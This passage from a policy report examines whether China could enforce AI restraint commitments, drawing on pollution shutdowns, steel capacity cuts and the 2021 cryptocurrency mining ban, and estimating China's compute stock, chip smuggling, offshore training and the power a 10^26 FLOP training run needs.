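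In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), the political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls such shutdowns "blunt force regulation". She sees them as a sign that Beijing has too little control over its own bureaucracy, though many people see them as proof of how much an authoritarian government can do.

According to this argument, selective enforcement requires someone to measure each factory's pollution, decide which factories have broken the limit and make those ones change. Local officials can protect a favoured company at every step, and Beijing can't easily tell whether a factory stayed open because it was clean or because officials protected it. If Beijing orders all the factories to close, it only has to check whether any are still running. It accepts the loss of clean factories because it doesn't trust local officials to pick out the polluting ones.

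On this view, the shutdowns are aimed mainly at officials. Van der Kamp's chapter *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* traces a case in southern China and finds that neither excess pollution nor surplus capacity explains why local authorities closed polluting industries so indiscriminately. The sequence of events better fits an effort to frighten officials into obeying the central government. Van der Kamp said in a 2023 interview with Made in China Journal, *Clean Air at What Cost?*, that political leaders tend to turn to these measures after failing for a long time to control pollution.

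One difficulty for this account is that Beijing officially forbids blanket shutdowns. The 2019 inspection rules made it an offence for local governments to respond to inspectors this way, and inspection teams were still warning against it in 2026. Local officials may sometimes close everything out of fear, without instructions from above. That would still support van der Kamp's larger point, because officials would have less reason to panic if they trusted inspectors to tell good factories from bad.

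If the argument applies to AI, Beijing might find a pause easier to enforce than a compute limit or a testing duty, because both of those depend on officials judging individual cases. If Beijing didn't trust those judgements, it could order the largest data centres to stop all training, including harmless work. This would be expensive, so the government would probably want to end the pause soon.

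### Steel, and the campaign against excess competition

Steel is a closer precedent for a compute limit, because Beijing tried to restrict how much an industry could produce. In February 2016 the State Council set out to remove 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual steelmaking capacity within five years. Local governments had kept weak mills open for the jobs and tax revenue. Beijing expected the cuts in steel and coal together to displace about 1.8 million workers and created a 100 billion yuan fund to help them.

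The most successful part of the drive was the closure of illegal induction furnaces. These melt scrap cheaply but can't properly refine it, and the weak steel they produced often ended up in buildings. Beijing had banned this steel years before, but small mills kept making it under local protection, and most of their output never entered the official statistics. In late 2016 central investigators investigated an illegal producer in Jiangsu, and the authorities punished more than a hundred officials. Beijing then gave every province until the end of June 2017 to close its furnaces. Officials reported shutting more than 600 companies with a combined capacity of about 140 million tonnes.

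Some furnaces later restarted, but the closures mostly lasted. An induction furnace is easy to recognise, so inspectors didn't have to judge how well it was run. The legal mills also benefited, because demand moved to them and prices rose. Official steel output went up in 2017 because legal steel was replacing steel that the official figures had left out.

The rules for legal mills worked less well. A company could build a new furnace only if it closed an old one of at least the same capacity, which was called a capacity swap. Some companies swapped furnaces that had already stood idle for years. Others built new ones that could produce much more than their official capacity. Beijing announced in 2018 that it had met its target of cutting 150 million tonnes of capacity early. Yet steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than a billion in 2020. The NDRC and MIIT suspended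 new swaps in January 2020, brought them back on stricter terms in 2021 and suspended them again in 2024.

In 2021 Beijing tried a simpler rule and told mills to make no more steel than they had the year before. Output fell by about 3%, partly because of a slump in construction. Officials could at least check compliance by comparing that year's tonnage with the previous year's.

Regulators could easily make the same mistake with computing power. If data centres could replace old chips one for one, a province might keep its chip count steady while its computing capacity multiplied. The 2021 rule is the better model because it limited mills' output. An equivalent rule for AI would count the FLOP used in each training run, which is much harder to observe than steel output.

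Since July 2025 Beijing has run a broader campaign against what it calls "involution", competition so fierce that companies keep cutting prices and nobody makes money. Local subsidies are part of the cause, because provinces all back the same fashionable industries and then keep their own companies going when there are too many. Xi asked officials that July whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

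The campaign's results were mixed by early 2026. Factory prices were still falling, but the year-on-year decline slowed from 3.6% in July 2025 to 1.9% in December. Steel output fell by 4.4% in 2025 to about 960 million tonnes, but exports reached a record of roughly 119 million, which suggests that weak demand at home caused much of the decline in output. In solar power, makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, set up a joint company in December 2025 to help reduce surplus capacity. Although another part of the government wanted the companies to coordinate, the market regulator warned them the following month not to fix prices or divide production among themselves.

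### What local governments have invested in AI

All eleven developers counted at the start are headquartered in one of four cities. ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu are in Beijing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou. MiniMax, StepFun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are in Shanghai, and Tencent and Huawei are in Shenzhen.

These cities pay for part of the industry's computing power, mainly through vouchers that cover a share of what companies pay to rent chips. Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year, and Hangzhou up to 250 million. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, along with smaller sums for data and for using models. Some cities also own stakes in laboratories, such as Zhipu.

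Beijing has limited power to object to local AI subsidies. Its fair competition regulations, in force since August 2024, restrict local subsidies for chosen companies but allow exceptions for policies that promote technological progress. Local governments can claim that almost any AI subsidy does this.

The data centres are more widely spread. In 2022 the central government approved a national plan, "East Data, West Computing", to build them in eight regions, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which have land and cheap electricity but few AI companies. For these provinces a data centre is mostly an investment project and a large customer for local power, and it employs few people once it is built. Some of these provinces also offer power discounts to data centres that use Chinese chips.

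How much a local government would lose depends on the commitment. A testing requirement would do a city little harm unless one of its companies failed the tests and couldn't release a model. The local internet office might then be tempted to favour the company by approving its filing without proper scrutiny. A compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect few of the start-ups that receive vouchers, since few could afford a training run that large. It would hurt the places that had built the largest clusters of chips to attract frontier laboratories.

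A pause would be worse for the four headquarters cities. Hangzhou has built much of its recent reputation on DeepSeek, and its officials would have to explain falling investment to superiors who had praised them for it a year earlier. But local officials would have less reason to fear unrest than they did with the steel mills, because a pause wouldn't put tens of thousands of people out of work. The companies could keep selling their existing models, and most of their engineers could find other jobs. Beijing could also make up for much of the lost money if it chose to.

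### A few laboratories or thousands of factories

A dozen AI laboratories in four cities should be much easier to supervise than China's factories. Environmental inspectors rotate around the country because they can't be everywhere at once. Beijing could keep a permanent team at every frontier AI developer with fewer people than it now sends out for a single round of environmental inspections. The four cities are also rich, and Greenstone and colleagues found more honest reporting in richer places, although they studied air pollution and the pattern may not hold for AI.

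The small number of AI companies also makes enforcement harder in one way, because a city's leaders have more reason to plead for a company they can't replace. Hangzhou has no substitute for DeepSeek, whereas Linyi could lose dozens of factories and still have others. The leaders can also plead their case at the top. The Party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, usually sit on the Politburo, which puts them above the minister-level officials who lead inspection teams. Inspectors did go to Beijing and Shanghai over pollution, so high rank doesn't always keep them out. Rank would matter more if the order came from a ministry than if it came from Xi.

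Concentration would probably help enforce a pause or a testing requirement more than it would hurt, as long as the central government sends its own inspectors and keeps them there. If it left enforcement to the cities, their record on pollution gives little reason to expect that they would report their most valuable companies.

A compute limit would lose much of this advantage in the inland provinces that host data centres. These are often poorer places, where under-reporting of pollution was worse. Some of the largest data centres there belong to China Mobile and other state-owned telecoms companies, which answer to Beijing and could ignore a county official much as the central power plants did. During the 2021 cryptocurrency ban, local governments in several of these regions had to shut down large numbers of computers, and some protected the miners.

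## The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second, and whoever guesses right first records the latest transactions and earns new coins. Like AI computing, mining needs specialised chips, cheap electricity and warehouses full of machines. In early 2021 China had almost half of the world's bitcoin mining. Beijing then banned it nationwide, which is the closest the party-state has come to shutting down an entire type of large-scale computing.

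### How the ban unfolded

Before the ban, Beijing tried a gentler approach. In January 2018 a committee led by the central bank told local governments to use electricity prices, taxes, land policy and environmental rules to "guide" miners out of the business, according to Caixin's *China Clamps Down on Preferential Treatment for Bitcoin Mines* (2018). Local governments also had to report regularly on the mines in their areas. In September 2019 China still had 75.5% of the world's hashrate, the computing power devoted to mining. By April 2021 its share had dropped to 46% as mining grew in the United States and Kazakhstan, according to Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021), written for a research centre at Cambridge University.

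By then the leadership had stronger reasons to act. According to Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown* (2021), officials had concluded that cryptocurrency miners' demand for power was encouraging illegal and dangerous coal mining. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) noted that Inner Mongolia had drafted a plan in February to end all cryptocurrency mining, partly to meet its energy targets, and had invited the public to report miners.

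On 21 May, a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading, Reuters reported. Provinces acted within weeks. On 9 June, officials in Xinjiang ordered miners in an industrial park that held some of China's largest mines to shut down by 2 p.m. that day, according to TechNode's *More Chinese provinces crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). Qinghai ordered all its mines to close the same day.

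Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining companies by 20 June, with daily reports on the shutdown, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. These were easy targets because their operators had registered with the government and set up in approved industrial zones, whereas smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, as The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* explained. Yunnan also had miners who bought power privately. Fortune (2021) pointed out that if officials there could make these miners connect to the state grid, they could cut them off later.

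On 24 September, the NDRC and ten other agencies published a notice that turned the campaign into a standing national policy. It prohibited new mines, required existing ones to wind down and made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It also barred power companies, and small hydropower stations in particular, from supplying miners, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021).

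Mines still winding down had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan charged 2, on top of a normal commercial price of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. Courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts, so a miner whose host failed to keep the machines running could no longer sue for the lost income.

Officials then looked for miners in state institutions. Investigators in Jiangsu found about 4,500 internet addresses connected with illegal mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Investigators could trace the machines because most miners connect to a pool, an online service that combines many miners' guesses and divides the income among them. The Jiangsu miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average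 of only 11 megawatts, or about 0.01% of the province's electricity.

In November the NDRC threatened to raise power prices for state companies that kept mining, as Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021) reported. The following June, Shanghai's industry and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to check its own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. An operator that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record.

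### How much mining came back

The estimates below come from Cambridge up to 2022 and from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, after that. An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

| Period | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Exahashes per second |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | About 70 |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 |
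| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

Neither the drop to zero nor the sudden return can be taken literally, because Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses that a few pools recorded, and a miner can make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Germany. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) calls it unlikely that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites within a month. It considers it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign addresses over the summer and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones again.

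The fall in the world total is better evidence, because anyone can estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, wherever the machines are. It fell by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). If China still had 46% of the total when the closures began, and all the lost computing was Chinese, then about 8 percentage points kept running, or roughly a sixth of China's industry. This estimate is rough because the pools that gave Cambridge their data had only about 37% of the network, but it suggests that most Chinese machines shut down. Many then went abroad, and by late December the world total had almost fully recovered.

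Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 145 exahashes per second in late 2025, third behind the United States and Russia. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of their software, so a false internet address matters less, though the result is still an estimate. How much electricity this takes depends on the machines. At an assumed 20 joules for every terahash, or trillion guesses:

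145 million terahashes per second × 20 joules per terahash = 2.9 billion watts, or 2.9 gigawatts

That is about the output of three large nuclear reactors. New machines typically need 14 to 17 joules per terahash and old ones more than 25, so the true figure could be closer to 2 gigawatts if most of the machines are new, or 4 if most are old.

China's falling share of global mining makes the ban look more successful than it was, because mining grew so much elsewhere. By late 2025 China had about twice the hashrate it had before the ban. Electricity use is a fairer comparison, since newer machines use less power per hash. Bitcoin used about 89 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2021, an average of 10 gigawatts, and China's 46% share of that is about 4.7 gigawatts. On these rough numbers, the illegal industry of 2025 used about 60% as much power as the legal one had.

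A new crackdown followed in Xinjiang in December 2025. An industry executive estimated that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline, with a loss of 100 exahashes per second, and *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported similar claims from other industry sources. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 100 exahashes per second on 1.3 gigawatts implies an average of 13 joules per terahash, which is implausibly efficient for so many machines. Network data pointed to a loss of only about 20 exahashes per second, according to *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) recorded a matching fall from 145 to 125 exahashes per second.

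Conventus Law's *China* reports that eight agencies renewed the ban on 6 February 2026 with the State Council's approval. They again ordered existing mines to close and also prohibited manufacturers from selling mining machines within China, according to ChainCatcher. China's hashrate has since slipped to about 115 exahashes. Philpot attributes the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the price of bitcoin had halved and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. China's share of the world total rose slightly over those months, so market conditions probably contributed more to the decline than enforcement did.

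### Xiao Yi and the Fuzhou "supercomputer"

The best-documented case of local protection began before the national ban. Xiao Yi became Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, in 2015. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany, where the city agreed to a data-centre project worth about $1.7 billion with Genesis Mining, a German company, and a local firm run by Lin Qingxing. The partners called it a supercomputing centre, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021).

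Lin's firm ran about 160,000 mining machines and used around a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. In 2018, Beijing told local governments to ease miners out. Xiao then had departments invent statistics and reclassify the firm's power use, according to state television, as cited in *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023). Xiao also arranged more than 2.4 billion yuan in subsidies, loans and guarantees. When other officials came to inspect, he told the firm to "put up a performance" as a cloud-computing business, according to *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023).

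Beijing had asked for regular reports on mining, but the man responsible for Fuzhou's reports was the mine's patron. The scheme seems to have been exposed because Lin cheated his German partner, Genesis Mining. In September 2018 his firm stopped paying Genesis its share and began keeping the coins. Genesis sued in Fuzhou, where the local government reportedly protected Lin, then went to the German embassy. The case reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics chips, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). The Block inferred that the resulting attention from senior officials exposed the mine, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

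The Party's discipline commission placed Xiao under investigation in May 2021 and expelled him that November, the first such expulsion over mining. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking 125 million yuan in bribes and to six years for abuse of power, according to Prensa Latina (2023). An official who sheltered a mine without taking money could therefore expect a much lighter sentence than Xiao's.

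### Success, failure or tolerance

The case for calling the ban a success rests on the summer of 2021, when China's mining industry, the world's largest, closed its registered sites within weeks of a signal from a vice-premier and before the NDRC had published its detailed rules. Provincial officials had energy targets to meet, and they could cut off a mine's electricity without the miner's cooperation. The campaign also avoided the weakness of the environmental inspections, because a mine without power can't restart when the inspectors leave unless its owner finds another supply.

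Four years after the ban, China still had gigawatts of illegal mining even though the state runs the grid, which supports the view that the ban failed. Miners used off-grid power and small, scattered sites, and much of the new activity was reportedly in the vast Xinjiang region. The December 2025 crackdown removed only about a seventh of the estimated total.

But someone in authority very likely knew about the rest. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* quoted a Xinjiang miner who said that new projects were under construction and that the region had more electricity than it could send elsewhere. A source at a machine maker added that cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centres. Canaan, a major manufacturer, reported in filings that 30.3% of its 2024 revenue came from China, up from 2.8% in 2022. Those sales were legal, as Beijing had let companies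 sell mining machines for more than four years while banning people from using them.

Tolerance therefore explains the rebound better than an inability to enforce the ban. China was short of power in the autumn of 2021, when miners were an obvious target, but parts of the country had a surplus by 2025. It is less clear who tolerated the mining. Local governments may have sheltered miners for the income, as Xiao did, while Beijing had other priorities and didn't look closely. The February 2026 notice suggests that the central government had not simply changed its mind. The distinction might matter little to a foreign partner in an AI restraint commitment, though, because training would resume either way.

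### How far mining resembles AI training

Frontier AI training would be much harder than mining to spread across many small sites. Each mining machine tests guesses independently and sends its pool very little data, so a thousand machines in ten sheds work about as well as a thousand in one building. Before the ban, miners moved their machines between provinces with the seasons. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the rainy season of 2020, when its hydropower was cheap. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. A developer could divide the work among a few large, well-connected sites, but not among hundreds of small sheds.

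Frontier training also differs from mining in the people it needs. A mine needs electricians and someone to replace broken machines, and its owner can stay anonymous. Frontier training needs specialists whom the authorities already know by name and whose travel they already control. A hidden mine can also earn money from its first day, because the bitcoin network rewards a correct guess wherever it comes from. A laboratory that trains a forbidden model earns nothing until it puts the model to use, and selling it openly would lead people to ask how it was made.

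These differences favour the state and make the first weeks of the mining ban a reasonable guide to a development pause. The likely targets would be large, registered and dependent on the grid, like the 26 companies in Sichuan. However, Beijing would have to want the result much more, because AI belongs with the industries it favours. The September notice described mining as contributing little to the economy and told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, which they were supposed to encourage.

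Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would lack several advantages they had with mining. Finding a bitcoin machine running is close to proof of an offence, because it can do nothing but mine. Finding AI chips running would prove little, since they have lawful uses. Inspectors can also detect mining machines by their contact with a mining pool, while a training run needn't contact anyone outside the company. The fall in hashrate when miners stopped was publicly visible, but there is no public measure of how much AI training is under way.

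AI companies could probably shift their computing abroad more easily than cryptocurrency miners did. Miners had to ship their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas, but an AI company can rent chips overseas without moving any hardware, as far as American restrictions allow.

Fuzhou's mine shows how much a friendly city government could hide even from visiting officials. The mine used graphics chips, the same broad family that AI developers use, and passed as a data centre for years. An illegal training run in a real AI data centre would need little concealment. The city wouldn't have to reclassify the electricity or stage a performance for inspectors, because the building, the chips and the power bill would all match the permits.

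## What Beijing can see of the computing power its companies use

Officials looking for a forbidden training run inside a lawful data centre would have to know which buildings hold large numbers of AI chips, who is using the chips and for what. Chinese agencies already collect a good deal of information about the buildings and some about the chips. They know much less about how the chips are used, and least about chips that companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

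### What the state already collects

Anyone who builds a large data centre must deal with several parts of the state before switching it on. Local planners approve the project and its expected power demand, and a state grid company connects it and meters its power use. State telecoms companies provide most of the network lines and own many of the buildings. China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China Mobile's managers, who answer to Beijing, know how many chips each customer rents.

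Officials could also count chips as they leave the factory or, for legal imports, as they pass through customs. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, has its AI chips made by a single manufacturer, SMIC. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. All Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But officials couldn't learn from these counts where the chips are now, and China has no known register that tracks each chip to its data centre.

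In 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, ordered a national survey of computing power. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) passed the order on to telecoms, cloud and data-centre companies on 17 April. They had until 22 April to describe every facility they had built, started or planned, including how many chips it held and what share of them were Chinese. The commission threatened to trace false figures back to whoever supplied them. But the companies reported the figures themselves, and the topics the commission listed did not include what the facilities were used to compute.

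The National Data Administration's rules for its 2025 survey of data resources quote the Statistics Law, which requires truthful answers but forbids officials to use data that identify a respondent for anything except statistics. If the survey of computing power falls under the same law, inspectors can't use a company's answers to enforce a limit against it. Beijing could easily create a separate reporting duty for enforcement, but companies would probably answer more carefully.

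Continuous monitoring is newer and covers only part of the country's capacity. Officials measure capacity in PFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. One PFLOPS is roughly the peak speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. At the end of July 2026, China had 2.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing, and the national monitoring platform covered 1.45 million of that, according to National Data Administration figures reported by 高 and 向 (2026) in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* ("China's AI computing reaches 2.45 million PFLOPS by the end of July"). The other 41% is equivalent to about a million H100s.

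MIIT has its own platform, which covered ten provinces in August 2025 and now covers all 31 provincial-level regions, according to the ministry's newspaper, 人民邮电报 (2026). The newspaper acknowledged past problems with scattered facilities, unclear totals and slow monitoring, and said the platform now lets officials establish how much computing power the country has.

Beijing doesn't seem to have an agreed total for the country's AI computing power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS for the same date, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The two may define AI computing differently, but the gap is equivalent to about 215,000 H100s, enough for seven training runs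 of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

Both platforms exist mainly to match idle chips with customers, which limits what they collect. An official action plan calls for linking the "public" computing capacity of leading companies by 2026 and nearly all public capacity by 2028. "Public" here seems to mean capacity that outsiders can rent, which would exclude a laboratory's private cluster. The most promising part is a monitoring system for the network's regional nodes. According to a construction plan on the Shanghai government's website, it would gather information in real time from the chips' operators, the platforms and the applications running on them. Enforcing a compute limit would require similar monitoring at every large cluster, including private ones.

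MIIT's plan for the years to 2030 includes more automated monitoring of computing power and energy efficiency. It also calls for clusters of 100,000 chips or more and a national total of 9,800 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News (2026). The ministry would therefore be developing its monitoring while trying to more than quadruple the computing power it has to monitor.

### How many chips China has

Outside estimates start from sales, company accounts and leaks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) added up the chips from every source open to Chinese companies, converting them into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

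| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese models need for training and use. That agreement makes the total more credible, but the ranges are wide because outsiders know so little about the smuggled and overseas chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because data on the country's computing infrastructure are opaque.

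ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 million without the smuggled ones. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That falls between the two estimates, so it doesn't clearly show whether officials counted the smuggled chips.

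American export rules strongly affect these numbers. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, whose peak speed is about the same as the H100's. The rule could allow up to a million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the American think tank IFP. That would increase the stock inside China by more than half. But in August the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still found H200 deliveries highly uncertain, and expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026. If Nvidia can fill the RTX Pro 5500 orders, they would raise the foreign share again.

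Beijing can most easily count Chinese-made chips and licensed imports. A strict American ban on chip exports encourages smuggling, which makes a Chinese limit on computing power harder to enforce.

### Smuggled chips

The most thorough public estimate of chip smuggling into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power.

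Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that American indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing or gone to China, which were equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and assumed that investigators had probably detected only about a quarter of the trade, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China by how much each seemed to sell, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, and gave an estimate of 700,000.

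A few cases account for most of the evidence. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, most of which they believe went to China. Journalists have questioned whether tens of thousands of chips are missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips when the Supermicro case became public, so another large indictment could easily change the estimates again. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024.

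Beijing may know more than outside researchers about the computing power its companies use. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade records can differ widely for legitimate reasons, and a server need not contain a banned chip. But if Epoch AI is right that smuggling explains most of the gap, Chinese officials logged many of the smuggled servers as they arrived.

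Chinese officials have little reason to trace smuggled chips any further. American law forbids exporting the chips to China, but selling them there isn't illegal, so no Chinese agency has a duty to catch the dealers. The chips also help Chinese laboratories compete, and some buyers belong to the state. C4ADS (2026), an American group that traces illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is far fewer than 660,000, but C4ADS found these purchases in the Chinese government's own records, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A full official list of smuggled chips would embarrass the government if it leaked, and could help American prosecutors.

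Companies have their own reasons not to declare the chips they use. A declaration might expose a supplier to prosecution in the United States. It could also cause trouble in China, because officials have pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and some provinces offer cheap power only to data centres that use them.

Even successful laboratories are vague about their hardware. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters then reported that some of the training had run on Huawei chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei never specified which stage of training used its chips, and the first stage needs far more computing than the later ones.

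Beijing could offer an amnesty to anyone who registered smuggled chips. Officials don't need to know how a chip entered the country to enforce a compute limit, so they could promise not to punish the owners and to keep the register secret. Companies might believe that promise until a foreign government asked to check the register. The request would most likely come from the American government, whose export laws the suppliers had broken.

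### Idle and misreported data centres

Local governments have built many data centres that few customers use. BTW Media reported that China had licensed more than 7,000 data centres, some running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that the NDRC had begun a review of the sector. In a November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, CAICT also found that use varied widely and that centres built by local governments or state investment companies were a particular concern. MIIT's national figure for use in June 2026 was 71.4%. That average can still include many nearly empty centres, and operators may define "use" differently, since a rack can be full of idle machines.

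Cities now have more reason to exaggerate their computing power than to hide it, because capacity attracts investment and pleases superiors. A compute limit would reverse that incentive. Inspectors would then have records that still overstated capacity in some places and had begun to understate it in others, and they would have trouble telling which was which.

Most idle centres would be little use for a forbidden frontier training run. CAICT estimates that the initial training of a large model needs a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while a small centre is enough to run a finished model or train a small one.

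Even in busy data centres, renting makes it harder for the state to see who is using chips and for what. An owner may report its chips accurately without knowing what a tenant computes on them, and a tenant that rents from several owners may not appear as a large user in any of their reports. To identify such tenants, the state would have to make owners name their customers, then add up each customer's use across the country.

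### Training abroad

Offshore training is the largest blind spot in ChinaTalk's estimate, at about a million H100-equivalents. To get that number, ChinaTalk counted the known data centres abroad that Chinese companies had built or rented, then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, run with the American company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in South-East Asia. Public lists of large clusters don't help much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 and lists their locations, but a cluster's location doesn't reveal who uses it.

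Chinese developers may be unable to use these chips for large training runs, because the chips are spread over many sites, most of them presumably too small for a frontier run. ChinaTalk had the same doubt for a different reason, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that distance from China shouldn't matter much for training, which seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results quickly with each other but the engineers supervising them can be anywhere. Some training has reportedly taken place abroad. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking.

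Chinese inspectors can't enter a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, but they can go to the head office of the company renting it and ask for contracts and payment records. Officials also already approve many of the engineers' trips abroad. The NDRC's draft rules on reporting overseas investments would help if a company built its own data centre abroad, though perhaps not if it rented one. An order to a large developer such as ByteDance, covering its training anywhere in the world, would probably work about as well abroad as in China. A small company working through a foreign affiliate would be harder to catch.

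The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on such rentals in November 2026. If the new rules work, more Chinese training will move back to places where Beijing can monitor it, but if they only push customers towards less scrupulous providers, both governments will see less of that training.

### Finding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This rate is about 40% of an H100's peak speed, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run needs roughly 40 megawatts.

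Chinese chips need more power for the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts before cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table uses that rate for Huawei's 910C chip, which has about 77% of an H100's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The table's last row assumes that the developer gets only half as much work out of the chips, which is possible with less mature software.

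| Chip | Share of peak speed used | Length of run | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 40% | 30 days | 96,000 | 135 |
| H100 class | 40% | 100 days | 29,000 | 40 |
| H100 class | 40% | 1 year | 7,900 | 11 |
| Huawei 910C | 40% | 100 days | 38,000 | 61 |
| Huawei 910C | 20% | 100 days | 75,000 | 122 |

China's illegal bitcoin miners were using about 2.9 gigawatts in late 2025, some seventy times the 40 megawatts that the 100-day run on H100s would use. If that much illicit demand could persist on and around a state-run grid, a meter reading of 40 megawatts would not expose a training run. The year-long run would use about as much power as the illegal miners in Jiangsu, whom investigators found through their internet addresses.

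The power would not be illicit in this case either. At Horinger, the 61-megawatt run would use about a third of the existing supply, and the grid company would see a customer using the power it had contracted for.

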